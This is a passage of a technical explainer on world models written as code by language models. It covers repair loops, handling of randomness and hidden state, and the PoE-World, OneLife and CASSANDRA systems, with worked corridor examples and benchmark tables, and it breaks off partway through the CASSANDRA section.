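# Randomness, hidden state and neural components in world models written as code

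## What a code world model is and where plain programs fail

A world model predicts how an environment will change from its present state if an agent takes a given action, so the agent can compare plans before committing to one. Most world models in machine learning are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large number of numerical weights. A code world model is an executable program, usually written by a language model, that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state, observation or reward. The part of the program that predicts the next state is called the transition function.

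A language model can also play the world model itself, by predicting the next state directly as text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models for text-based agents, separate the two arrangements by asking what carries out the transition: in a code world model, the language model is only the author. This makes planning far cheaper. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, timed both on CartPole, a simulated pole that balances on a moving cart. GPT-4 Turbo took 2.2 seconds to predict one step and a program took 0.00005 seconds. On the three environments in that test, none of GPT-4 Turbo's direct predictions was right. (Meta's language model of the same name, which *CWM* (2025) introduces, is a different thing: a 32-billion-parameter neural network trained on records of Python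 programs as they run.)

The other attraction is that people can read a program, so they can check an agent's model of its world before relying on it. A program alone is enough for games with fixed rules and a fully visible state. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote programs for Connect Four that reproduced every test transition. A standard search algorithm planning with those programs beat the same language model, choosing moves directly, by 29 games to 1. Plain programs do badly when outcomes depend on chance, part of the state is hidden, or the input is raw images or text. Since 2024, researchers have handled these conditions by combining code with fitted weights, neural networks, lookup tables or calls to a language model. Each of these additions moves some of the prediction out of the code that people can read.

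### Writing, testing and repairing a transition function

Take a robot in a corridor of numbered cells. Its state has two entries, the cell it stands in and its battery charge, which drops by one with every action. A language model that has read a short description of the robot might write this:

```python
def transition(state, action):
    cell, battery = state["cell"], state["battery"]
    if action == "forward":
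        cell = cell + 1
    return {"cell": cell, "battery": battery - 1}
```

Testing the program requires recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the robot took, and the next state. The program runs on each recorded state and action, and a checker compares its output with the recorded next state. Every mismatch goes back to the language model together with the faulty program and a request to fix it.

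```python
wrong = [(s, a, s2) for s, a, s2 in recorded if transition(s, a) != s2]
while wrong:
    transition = ask_llm_to_repair(transition, wrong)
    wrong = [(s, a, s2) for s, a, s2 in recorded if transition(s, a) != s2]
```

Two groups arrived at this repair loop independently in 2024. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built it into an agent that gathers its own data. WorldCoder represents a state as a set of objects, each with a name, a position and further fields that depend on its type; a door, for instance, has one field for open or closed and another for locked or unlocked. GPT-4 writes and repairs the program. The condition for leaving it alone is logical and allows no exceptions. With D for the store of recorded transitions and T̂ for the program's transition function, it reads:

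T̂(s, a) = s′ for every (s, a, s′) in D

The program's rewards must match the record in the same way. Tang and colleagues also require what they call optimism, which means that, according to the program, some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to a reward. An agent that plans with an optimistic program either reaches the goal or finds a transition that the program got wrong, which becomes the next error to repair. From this they show that the agent needs at most d × (K + 1) actions to reach the goal. Here d is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between any two states, and K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one rules out some program that the others allow. The proof assumes that the planner is perfect and that the true environment is among the programs under consideration.

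A worked example in the WorldCoder paper shows how the loop learns a rule. In Minigrid, a family of small grid games with keys, doors and boxes, the first program covered only turning left and right. GPT-4 then wrote a rule for moving forward that didn't account for locked doors. When the planner sent the agent towards a locked door, the agent stayed where it was, and the next version of the program added the condition that nothing moves if the door ahead is locked. After several more rounds, WorldCoder had a correct model of the task, having started from nothing and used no more than 100 actions. PPO, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm, had made too little progress to learn from on the same task after 300 million actions.

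The results on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, are similar. WorldCoder had a working model after about 50 actions. This took about 400,000 tokens, which cost $15, and WorldCoder needed no further calls to the language model to play. GPT-4 surely knew Sokoban already, as the authors admit. But ReAct, a method in which the language model reasons its way to each move, had the same knowledge and solved only 15% of the basic levels, and WorldCoder also learned a variant with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them.

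Dainese and colleagues took their data from recordings made beforehand, usually ten runs of at most 100 steps, along with a written description of the environment. Their program is a Python class whose `step` function returns the next state, the reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. The search method, GIF-MCTS, grows a tree of candidate programs. At each turn it asks the language model for one of three things: to generate new lines from a partial program, to improve a program after seeing one wrong prediction and the right answer, or to fix a crash. A program's accuracy is the average over all recorded transitions of

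⅓ (next state correct) + ⅓ (reward correct) + ⅓ (end flag correct)

where each bracket counts as 1 or 0. This is a measure of fidelity, that is, of how closely predictions match what happens. It is also a score on the same recordings that guided the search, so it can flatter a program. To measure decision usefulness, meaning how well an agent performs when it plans with the model, they let a planner use the program and rescaled its reward so that 0 is the level of random actions and 1 is the level of the same planner with the true environment. They call this the normalized return. Their benchmark has 18 environments, and a few of the results with GPT-4 Turbo give its range:

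| Environment | Accuracy | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CliffWalking (grid with a cliff edge) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Taxi (grid with a passenger) | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Blackjack | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated running robot) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Ant (simulated four-legged robot) | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Averaged over the environments with a few discrete actions, accuracy was 0.91 and normalized return 0.81. In the environments with continuous actions, mostly simulated robots, the averages were 0.40 and 0.26. Small errors can greatly reduce return. On a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game that comes with a written manual, a program with accuracy 0.71 earned a normalized return of only 0.31. When GIF-MCTS had more calls and reached accuracy 1.00, the return also rose to 1.00. Dainese and colleagues attribute much of the gap to mistakes about how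 episodes end, because winning states are rare in the recordings and a planner cannot aim for a reward that the program fails to predict. On the same benchmark, *Agent2World* (2025) later reported a normalized return 0.132 above that of GIF-MCTS, although the accuracies on discrete environments differed by only 0.003, so accuracy and usefulness for decisions need to be measured separately.

Both groups stated their assumptions. Tang and colleagues restrict WorldCoder to deterministic environments, in which the same state and action always lead to the same next state, and they give the program the whole state. Before applying it to AlfWorld, a simulated household, they rewrote AlfWorld as a list of facts that left nothing hidden. Dainese and colleagues list as their first assumption that environments are deterministic and fully observable, and they held still the monsters in Read to Fight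 Monsters, which normally move at random. These assumptions were normal in the field. As late as 2026, in *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues wrote that earlier research on world models written as programs had kept to simple, deterministic environments.

### Chance

Now suppose the corridor floor is slippery. The robot starts in cell 0 with a battery charge of 100 and tries "forward" ten times. It advances eight times, but on the fourth and eighth tries its wheels spin and it stays in place. The environment is stochastic, meaning that the same state and action can lead to different outcomes by chance.

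A standard way to score a model of such an environment is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to what happened. The program above gives probability 1 to advancing and 0 to everything else. Its score is 8 ln 1 + 2 ln 0, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so is the total. A program that never lets the robot move also scores minus infinity, so the measure cannot tell a rule that is right four times out of five from one that is mostly wrong. A program that returns both outcomes with their probabilities, 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for staying, scores

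8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2 ≈ −5.0

and no other fixed probability does better on these ten trials.

The repair loop will not find that program. It has no use for probabilities; it sends the two slips back as errors, and the language model looks for a condition that separates them from the eight successes. The battery stood at 97 on the fourth try and at 93 on the eighth. So the repaired program may well read:

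```python
    if action == "forward" and battery not in (97, 93):
        cell = cell + 1
```

This program reproduces all ten transitions. Its log-likelihood is 0, the highest possible, compared with −5.0 for the program that describes the floor correctly. But it is wrong about the floor. It would predict a second run of ten transitions from a full battery correctly only if the wheels slipped at exactly the same two moments, which has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.7%.

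If the state had contained no battery entry, the loop would have failed more obviously. The record would hold two attempts from cell 3 with different results, and no deterministic function can return both. States with many objects and fields nearly always contain some accidental difference that can serve as the basis for a false rule. The loop adds a condition after a failed prediction, which is also how WorldCoder learned about locked doors. In a deterministic world, each failed prediction permanently rules out a wrong program, and the bound on the number of actions depends on this. On a slippery floor, predictions keep failing indefinitely.

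Dainese and colleagues faced a related problem when they applied GIF-MCTS to ordinary programming puzzles. The prompt for improving a program contains the right answer to a failed test, and a language model could copy that answer into the code, so they kept half of the tests out of the prompts. Held-out data would also expose the battery rule, but would not repair it as long as the test is an exact match. A program that draws a random number and advances the robot in 80% of cases, just as the real floor does, matches the real outcome with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while the naive program that always advances matches it with probability 0.80. Exact matching therefore gives the wrong model a higher score, even with unlimited data. Dainese and colleagues acknowledge in their section on limitations that under chance or hidden state there is "no set result for a given input" against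 which to check a prediction.

Blackjack, which is in the benchmark despite the assumption of determinism, may be an example of randomness causing a plain program to fail. The cards are drawn at random, and neither language model tested produced a perfectly accurate program for it. This is weak evidence by itself, since results were worse on Acrobot, a swinging double pendulum with no randomness in its motion.

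### Hidden state

A door now stands after cell 5, and a caretaker locks it on about half of all days. The robot cannot tell from its sensors whether the door is locked. This is called partial observability, which means the agent sees only part of the state that determines what happens next.

Over many days, "forward" from cell 5 succeeds 40% of the time, because the door is open on half of the days and the wheels grip in 80% of tries on those days. A program that assigns this cell a probability of 0.4 matches the long-run average but is wrong on every individual day. If the robot has already failed twice this morning, the door is very probably locked and a third try has about a 3% chance of success, but the program still predicts 40%. Whether the door is locked stays the same all day, and a program can use that only by keeping a record of earlier attempts. This problem did not arise with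 WorldCoder's locked door, because the lock was a field in the state.

The standard mathematical description of acting under chance and hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of

- a set of states s, a set of actions a and a set of observations o;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
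- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance that the agent then observes o;
- a reward function R(s, a), usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

If the observation always shows the full state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process, the setting of WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS. If every probability is also 0 or 1, T is a plain function like the first corridor program.

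An agent in a POMDP cannot plan from the state, so it plans from a belief, its model's current estimate of the hidden state. Some systems keep a single best guess. The full version is a probability distribution b(s), and Bayes' rule gives the way to revise it after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum combines the old belief with the transition probabilities to forecast the next state. The factor O then shifts probability toward the states that make the observation likely. The divisor P(o | b, a) is the numerator summed over all s′, so the new probabilities add up to one.

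In the corridor, the robot starts the day with a probability of 0.5 that the door is locked. It tries "forward" at cell 5 and stays where it is. This always happens if the door is locked, and happens with probability 0.2 if it is open. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for locked and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for open, so the probability that the door is locked rises to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. A second failure would raise it to 0.96, while a single success would lower it to zero. When there are too many states to sum over, a particle filter approximates this calculation using a sample of guessed states.

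The update itself is generic, so a language model has to write only T and O. The repair loop breaks down again here, because the record contains observations but no true next states to compare predictions with. One remedy is hidden-state supervision, which gives the learner the true hidden states after the fact, even though the agent could not see them while acting. In the caretaker example, the learner would see the caretaker's log at the end of each week. This turns the problem back into one of ordinary recorded transitions, but many real environments don't provide such data.

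### Perception

The corridor program reads `state["cell"]`, but a robot with a camera has only an image. Even a modest colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, nearly all of which change when the robot rolls forward one cell. The rule "forward adds one" still holds for cells, but nobody could write an equivalent rule for brightness values. Free text poses a milder form of the problem. "You are standing before a heavy door" and "A heavy door blocks your way" may describe the same state, but an exact comparison treats them as two.

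Something therefore has to turn pixels or sentences into named objects before the code can run. Tang and colleagues list the need for symbolic, discrete states as a limitation of their approach. They mention pretrained object detectors as the obvious remedy, and models that read images and text together as an alternative. Dainese and colleagues suggest a model that converts images to text. Either way, a neural network now supplies the program's input, and the program treats the network's mistakes as facts. If a detector misplaces the robot by one cell in one of every twenty images, the record fills with jumps and stalls that never happened, and a repair loop would write rules for those as well.

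### Readability, and three questions for hybrid models

Readability here means how well a person can tell from a model's text what it will predict and why. Writing the model in Python does not guarantee this. The battery rule's predictions are clear from its text, but a reader who knows anything about batteries will see that the "why" is missing. Similarly, a reader can tell what to expect from the 0.8 in the stochastic program, but not why wheels slip.

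One of the programs that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for Ant, a simulated walking robot, replaces the physics with a single line that adds random noise to the state and ignores the action. A comment above the line calls it a simplified simulation. Anyone reading the code can see within a minute that it predicts nothing about walking. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's Ant model has a normalized return of 0.69 on the benchmark, one of the best figures among the simulated robots. This is probably because Ant gives a reward for every step the robot remains upright and penalizes large movements, so a planner that has learned only to keep still does rather well.

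Hybrid models make the reader's job harder, since part of each prediction comes from a component that nobody can read. The boundary is the place in such a model where code passes data to that component or takes data from it. What the readable code leaves unpredicted is the residual, and the word extends to whatever supplies it; a neural residual is a trained network in that role. Three questions bring out how much a reader can still learn:

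1. What does the code delegate?
2. What crosses the boundary, in each direction?
3. How much of the prediction comes from the delegated part?

Suppose the chance that the corridor robot's wheels grip depends on the floor in ways no one can state, so a small neural network replaces the constant 0.8. The network takes the cell and the battery charge and returns the probability of advancing, a number between 0 and 1. The rest of the code only lets the robot stay or move one cell, so a reader can rely on that limit without inspecting the network, however inaccurate its output is. A program whose only line is `return network(state, action)` is also valid Python, but it leaves the whole prediction to the network, so a reader can't rule out any outcome from the code alone.

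An experiment can answer the last question where reading cannot. The experimenter replaces the delegated component with something trivial, such as the constant 0.8, and measures how far the scores fall. Fidelity and decision usefulness may fall by very different amounts. For example, whether the door is locked affects only one cell of a long corridor, so a model that gets it wrong will still predict most steps correctly, but a planner using it may keep pushing against the locked door.

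## Randomness from many weighted programs: PoE-World

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds a world model from many programs instead of one. PoE stands for "product of experts", and each expert is a short Python program that covers one regularity of the environment, such as the direction in which a conveyor belt carries the player. A language model writes hundreds of experts, a numerical optimizer gives each one a weight, and the prediction is a weighted combination of them all. The transition function contains no neural network, and the weights are the only part of it not written as code.

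The test environments were two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Pong is a simple version of table tennis. In Montezuma's Revenge, a character climbs ladders and ropes and jumps over a moving skull to fetch a key. The second game is notoriously hard for learning agents because a player needs at least 100 well-chosen actions to earn the first reward.

### From rules to probabilities

PoE-World represents each frame of a game as a list of objects, each with a type, a bounding box and two velocities. An expert reads this list and the player's action, and sets one value. Here is a simplified version of an expert for Montezuma's Revenge:

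```python
def conveyor_belt(objects, action):
    if action == "NOOP" and objects.player.touches("conveyor_belt"):
        objects.player.velocity_x = -1
    return objects
```

(NOOP means taking no action.) The code is deterministic, so a separate step turns its output into probabilities. That step gives the highest probability to the value the expert set and spreads the rest over the alternatives. If the expert doesn't set a value, or its condition isn't met, all possible values get equal probability.

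PoE-World then multiplies the experts' distributions together, after raising each to the power of its weight. For a single feature of the next frame, such as the player's horizontal velocity, the probability of a value v is

p(v | h) = (1/Z) · p₁(v | h)^θ₁ · p₂(v | h)^θ₂ · p₃(v | h)^θ₃ · …

where h is the history of frames and actions so far, pᵢ is the distribution from expert i, θᵢ is its weight, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

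Suppose the velocity can be −2, 0 or 2, and two experts disagree about it. Expert A has a weight of 1 and expert B a weight of 0.5.

| Velocity | −2 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Expert B to the power 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.894 |
| Product of A and the line above | 0.253 | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| Divided by the total, 0.374 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

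Together, the two deterministic programs give a prediction with two plausible outcomes. If both weights were 1, the probabilities would be 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47.

Multiplying the experts' probabilities has two advantages over averaging them. If two experts both put 0.8 on the same velocity, with weights of 1, the product gives it 0.97, whereas an average would stay at 0.8. An expert with equal probabilities for every value multiplies everything by the same number, which dividing by Z then removes, so the model can hold hundreds of irrelevant experts without diluting the few that apply. Without the noise, an expert would give zero to every value except the one it predicts, and since zero to any positive power is still zero, one mistaken expert could rule out what happened.

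### Writing, weighting and deleting experts

Learning starts from a recording of someone playing the game. The language model, GPT-4o, receives short stretches of it as text, one type of object at a time. Ten routines prompt the model about things such as how objects move on their own or when they appear and vanish. The routine for the effects of actions first prompts it for four possible reasons for a change, and then for a program for each reason. Many of these programs must be wrong. In the prompt's example, a player moves upwards while touching both a ladder and an unidentified object, and the suggested reasons include contact with the ladder and, separately, contact with the other object.

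PoE-World reports that asking a language model for simple deterministic code was much more effective than asking for probabilistic programs, which specify the probabilities of their outcomes. This is presumably because language models have seen far more ordinary Python.

The optimizer then chooses the weights that maximize the log-likelihood of the recorded frames, with a penalty on large weights. PoE-World deletes every expert whose weight is below 0.01. It repeats the whole process as the agent plays and collects more frames.

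In the slippery corridor, this procedure can recover from a mistake that the repair loop could not. The language model might still write the false battery rule as an expert, and the optimizer would give it a substantial weight after the first ten tries. But on later days the robot usually advances at the two battery charges in the rule, so the fitted weight would fall towards zero and PoE-World would delete the expert.

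The weights can account for slips even if no program mentions slipping. For example, a single expert for "forward advances the robot" might give probability 0.9 to advancing and 0.1 to staying, which is too confident for the slippery floor. Raising each probability to the power of the expert's weight, 0.63, gives 0.94 and 0.23. Dividing these by their sum gives the correct probabilities, 0.80 and 0.20.

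In their conference slides, Piriyakulkij and colleagues recommend a stochastic model scored by log-likelihood even when the environment is deterministic, because exact matching rewards only perfect predictions and video games are too intricate to predict perfectly. So when PoE-World gives an event a probability of 0.2, the probability alone does not show whether the event is really random or the experts simply describe it badly.

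### History in place of a hidden variable

The formula conditions on the whole history h, whereas a POMDP would use a hidden state. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose the history because it keeps the experts independent. Their example is how long the player has been falling, which no single frame shows. If the model stored this duration as a hidden variable, every expert would have to take it as input and return it as output, so adding it would mean revising all of them, including those unrelated to falling. Instead, only the expert that needs the duration has to compute it from the history.

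In principle, an expert could handle the caretaker's door in the same way, by counting how often the robot has failed to get through this morning. The examples in the paper's appendix are simpler and use only the current objects and action. Past frames affect later predictions because some experts predict several frames at once. When the player jumps right from a platform, for example, one expert sets the player's next seven vertical velocities to −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9 (negative is up). Its prediction still applies three frames later, even though the player may then look much the same as after stepping off a ledge. That is enough for jumps and falls. Handling an enemy's plans or a face-down card would require inferring something that no earlier frame has shown, and neither Atari game tests that.

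### Hard constraints

To keep the calculation manageable, PoE-World calculates each feature's probabilities separately and multiplies them, which loses any connection between features. If a creature moves either one step left or one step up, with equal chances, the best such model gives each move a probability of 0.25. The remaining 0.5 is split between a diagonal move and staying put, neither of which ever happens.

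The experts are also vague about physics. In Montezuma's Revenge they predict a generic downward path for a falling player and don't calculate the landing exactly. PoE-World therefore adds hard constraints, which are further programs from the language model that look at a whole predicted scene and accept or reject it. The formula for a complete next frame o′ becomes

p(o′ | h) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(o′ | h)^θᵢ · 1[c₁(o′) or c₂(o′) or …]

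where the bracket counts as 1 if at least one constraint cⱼ holds and as 0 otherwise. PoE-World learned four constraints for Montezuma's Revenge. The player's feet should be level with the top of a platform or a conveyor belt, or the player's body should line up with the centre of a ladder or a rope.

Satisfying one constraint is enough because Atari physics is peculiar. A player climbing down a ladder overlaps the platform the ladder is attached to, so a model that required every constraint to hold would reject a legitimate scene. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think that requiring all of them would be better in the real world. The constraints are not used when fitting the weights, because the optimizer relies on gradients and an accept-or-reject test does not provide useful ones.

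### Results on Atari

The demonstration for each game had fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play, and showed the mechanics without showing how to win. In the Montezuma's Revenge demonstration, the player never scored a point. The agents could then take up to 3,000 steps in the game. WorldCoder received the same demonstrations, the same planner and the same $20 budget for calls to the language model. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also built a variant of each game and gave the agents no demonstration of it. Pong-Alt has three balls and three opponents, and Montezuma's Revenge-Alt rearranges the platforms and ladders and adds more skulls.

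| Method | Pong | Pong-Alt | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21, so PoE-World still loses clearly. PPO needs more than a million steps to overtake it. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a positive score means the agent fetched the key, PPO had still scored nothing after 20 million steps.

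The two scores of 100 are less reliable than they look. The planner has a random element and can succeed or fail with the same world model, so the team ran it three times on each model and treated the repeats as part of training. Five of nine attempts reached the key in the original game, and four of nine did in the variant. Without the hard constraints, two of nine succeeded in each game. The constraints may well help, but with so few attempts, a gap in their favour as large as 5 to 2 would turn up about one time in six even if they made no difference.

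PoE-World predicted the complete next observation correctly for 31% of 1,000 frames from random play in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. When each attribute of each moving object was scored separately, PoE-World got 76% right and WorldCoder 58%. PoE-World scored 93% by this second measure on the demonstration, so a fair part of what it had learned did not carry over to new situations. Removing the hard constraints lowered its accuracy on complete observations only from 31% to 30%. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suspect that the constraints rarely correct a wrong prediction and only keep wrong predictions close enough to reality for a long plan to work.

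The learned model was also useful for pretraining. PPO normally needed a million steps in the real game to do better than random play, but 200,000 were enough after it had trained inside PoE-World's model.

A later test by another group was much less favourable to PoE-World. In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one deterministic program per game, from selected transitions and a background file that can include the coordinates of the maze walls. They compared its predictions with PoE-World's by holding an action for eight frames in the model and in the real game, and counted a prediction as correct only if the player ended on exactly the same pixel in both. In Montezuma's Revenge, for the actions the planner went on to take, PoE-World was correct 0.3% of the time and the single program 48.7%.

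This result comes from using one language model as the planner, and the agents reached five of eight subgoals with either world model. With another planner, PoE-World was right 11% of the time and the single program was never right. An exact match after eight frames is also a hard test for a model that spreads its probability over several outcomes. The wall coordinates must have helped the single program too. On random frames from Alien, a maze game with unpredictable enemies, PoE-World did better (24% against 15%, over all available actions). Still, the 0.3% result suggests that PoE-World's experts are far less precise over several frames than its game scores imply.

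PoE-World's planner first uses the world model to find which objects the player can reach from which others, then searches for a route to the key and works out the individual moves along it. The PoE-World paper reports that most runs took less than a day, with about 100 processors for part of the work. Dong and colleagues replaced the planner because it did not finish within the time they allowed.

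### Where the objects come from

PoE-World takes a list of objects as input rather than pixels. A tool called OCAtari supplies the list by reading the parts of the Atari console's memory that researchers have found to hold each object's position. It missed some objects and got some bounding boxes wrong. Since most experts depend on whether two objects touch, a box that is a few pixels off can make a true rule false. Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected OCAtari by hand for Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They say they did not try the rest of the Atari collection because every game would need such corrections.

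The evidence for PoE-World covers two games in which people had already solved perception. The PoE-World slides list the reliance on contacts between objects as a lesson learned, and add that "not everything is nice objects". *OPINE-World* (2026), which extends WorldCoder to puzzle games whose symbols and goals are unknown at the start, similarly criticizes both WorldCoder and PoE-World for needing an accurate division of the scene into objects, which it says is rarely available.

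### Reading 4,000 lines

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code, and WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. The shorter program is badly wrong. It lets the player fly around the map and includes an ability to fire bullets that the game does not have. But it is easy to read, so a reader could spot both mistakes in minutes.

Each expert in PoE-World is just as legible, but one expert alone doesn't determine a prediction. To work out what the model predicts when the player presses "left" beside a ladder, a reader has to find all the experts whose conditions hold, look up their weights and combine them. The arithmetic is manageable. When the peaks have the same shape, the weights of experts that predict the same value add up, and the odds between two values depend on the difference between their totals. In the earlier example, the totals were 1 for a velocity of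 −2 and 0.5 for a velocity of 2, and each peak was 8 times as high as the noise. The odds in favor of −2 are therefore 8^(1 − 0.5), or about 2.8 to 1, which matches the probabilities of 0.68 and 0.24.

A person can thus explain any prediction afterwards with a short table of the active experts, which is an advantage over a neural network. Working out the prediction beforehand by reading the code is much harder, because ten experts with weights of 0.1 together count as much as one with a weight of 1, and they could be anywhere in the 4,000 lines. A weight is also poor evidence that a particular rule is true, because when two experts make the same prediction under nearly the same conditions, the optimizer can divide the weight between them in almost any proportion.

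### OneLife: laws with preconditions

Khan and colleagues' system, OneLife, keeps the weighted product but learns a different kind of program, which they call a law. A law's precondition tests whether it applies to the current state and action, and its effect gives a distribution for the few values it governs. The product for each value includes only the laws that apply and make a prediction about that value. For example, one law applies when the player tries to make a stone pickaxe and has at least one piece of wood and one of stone. Its effect removes one of each and adds a pickaxe. A reader who knows the game can see that the law omits the requirement for a nearby crafting table.

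The test environment is Crafter-OO, a version of the survival game Crafter in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. Khan and colleagues rebuilt it so that the program receives the entire state of the game. OneLife therefore handles randomness but not hidden state. The state includes the internals of the random number generator, so a program could, in theory, predict every move of every zombie. Khan and colleagues chose not to attempt this because the program would have to copy the order in which the game draws its random numbers, which nobody would regard as a law of that world.

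OneLife learns from one episode, without rewards. A language model explores with only general hints about survival games and survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random actions. A language model then proposes laws for every change in the recorded episode, and an optimizer fits their weights.

Khan and colleagues tested the model by having it rank the true next state among 6 to 10 impossible ones, in which, for instance, a cow had teleported or the player had crafted the wrong item. They recorded how often the true state got the highest probability, and the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. They also counted the edits needed to turn a predicted state into the real one. Their version of PoE-World uses OneLife's exploration and laws, and differs from OneLife only in how it fits the weights.

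| World model | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no fitting | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife's laws and fitting | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

OneLife had a higher mean reciprocal rank than the PoE-World version in 16 of 23 scenarios, each of which tests one game mechanic. But in four cases out of five, OneLife still gave some impossible state a higher probability than the true state, which typically ranked second or third.

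An expert that gives every outcome equal probability should be equivalent to a law that does not apply, because a uniform factor cancels, as shown above, and changing its weight has no effect on the likelihood. Khan and colleagues instead regard the uniform predictions of irrelevant experts in PoE-World as noise, and so attribute the improvement over PoE-World to the preconditions. The measured gap probably has more to do with implementation details, and PoE-World's fitting did worse here than no fitting at all.

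Only a small test has checked whether OneLife's model is useful for making decisions. Khan and colleagues wrote a good plan and a bad plan for each of three scenarios and ran both in the model. The good plan scored higher all three times, which would happen by chance one time in eight. In the zombie-fighting scenario, the real rewards were 2.0 for making a sword first and 1.0 for attacking at once. The model predicted 2.03 and 1.67, so it overestimated the reward for attacking at once by 67%.

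Removing the fitted weights (the row without fitting) lowers the share of true states ranked first from 18.7% to 13.0% and slightly improves the number of edits. Most of OneLife's accuracy in producing a next state must therefore come from the laws, which people can read, while the weights matter more for ranking alternatives.

The weights matter most where the game is random. OneLife's law for zombies is deterministic and moves each one a step towards the player, horizontally if possible. For skeletons there are two laws. One keeps every nearby skeleton where it is because, according to its comment, the recording showed no change. The other gives equal probability to a step in either direction and to staying still. Both laws apply whenever a skeleton is near, and they contradict each other, so the predicted probability that it moves depends on their weights.

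## Code for the certain part, neural networks for the random part: CASSANDRA

PoE-World and OneLife get their probabilities by weighting programs against each other. This suits a variable with a few possible values, such as a skeleton's next step, but a shop's takings tomorrow could be almost any amount. In *CASSANDRA*, Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) use code only for quantities that follow fixed rules and train a neural network for each random one. A causal graph, built with a language model's help, shows which random quantities influence which others. They tested this on two simulated businesses, a coffee shop and a theme park.

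### Splitting the state

CASSANDRA's motivating example is a pizzeria that might buy a better oven. The oven's price and the shorter preparation time are certain, but its effect on customer satisfaction, and therefore on sales, is partly random.

CASSANDRA sorts the variables of the state into two groups accordingly. From here on, s stands for the deterministic variables only, x stands for the stochastic ones, and a prime marks their values after action a. The transition probability is then

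p(s′, x′ | s, x, a) = p(s′ | s, x, a) · p(x′ | s, s′, x, a)

This factorization follows from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any way of sorting the variables. The modeling assumption is that the first factor equals 1 for the value of s′ that a program returns and 0 for every other value. The program runs first, and the neural networks then predict x′ from its output and other inputs.

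In the slippery corridor, the battery charge would belong to s and the cell number to x. The repair loop would never see a slip as an error, so it would have no reason to write the false rule about battery charges. But the true rule, "forward adds one", would leave the code as well, because each variable belongs entirely to one side. (A hybrid digital twin, which adds a neural correction to the output of an equation, lets both parts contribute to the same number.)

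The same problem affects the closing balance in both businesses. CASSANDRA treats the balance as stochastic because it depends on the day's random takings, so a neural network predicts it. The network therefore has to learn from examples how much the balance falls when the park buys a carousel, even though the manual lists the price.

Someone has to specify which of CASSANDRA's variables are deterministic. Lymperopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but say the division is natural in many realistic settings. That seems fair for a business, where it is easy to see that the date is deterministic and the number of customers is random. The division is harder to make in an unfamiliar environment, and assigning a random variable to the code by mistake would repeat the problem with the battery rule.

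CASSANDRA describes its environments as POMDPs but keeps no belief about the hidden state. It predicts tomorrow from today's observation and the action, so whatever the agent can't observe, such as how hungry each guest is, becomes part of the randomness. This probably matters little in a theme park, where the guests go home in the evening, but it would matter more at the caretaker's door, where the model could not use the robot's earlier failures.

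### Repairing one function at a time

The code half consists of many small functions. A precondition function checks one requirement for an action, an action function returns the action's direct effects, and a dynamic function returns the changes that happen every day regardless. For a theme park they might look like this, in much simplified form:

```python
def can_afford(state, action):       # precondition function
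    return state["money"] >= PRICES[action["ride"]]

def build_ride(state, action):       # action function
    return {"rides": state["rides"] + [action["ride"]]}

def next_day(state):                 # dynamic function
    return {"day": state["day"] + 1}
```

The action and dynamic functions return only what changes, because language models are better at predicting changes than at reproducing a whole state. If any precondition fails, the action has no effect, but the dynamic function still runs.

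GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the first version of the code from the game's manual without seeing any data. The code is then repaired using 300 recorded transitions from the theme park, and in half of them the player's action failed. Ordinary play would contain far fewer failures, but Lymperopoulos and colleagues found that they are necessary for learning strong preconditions.

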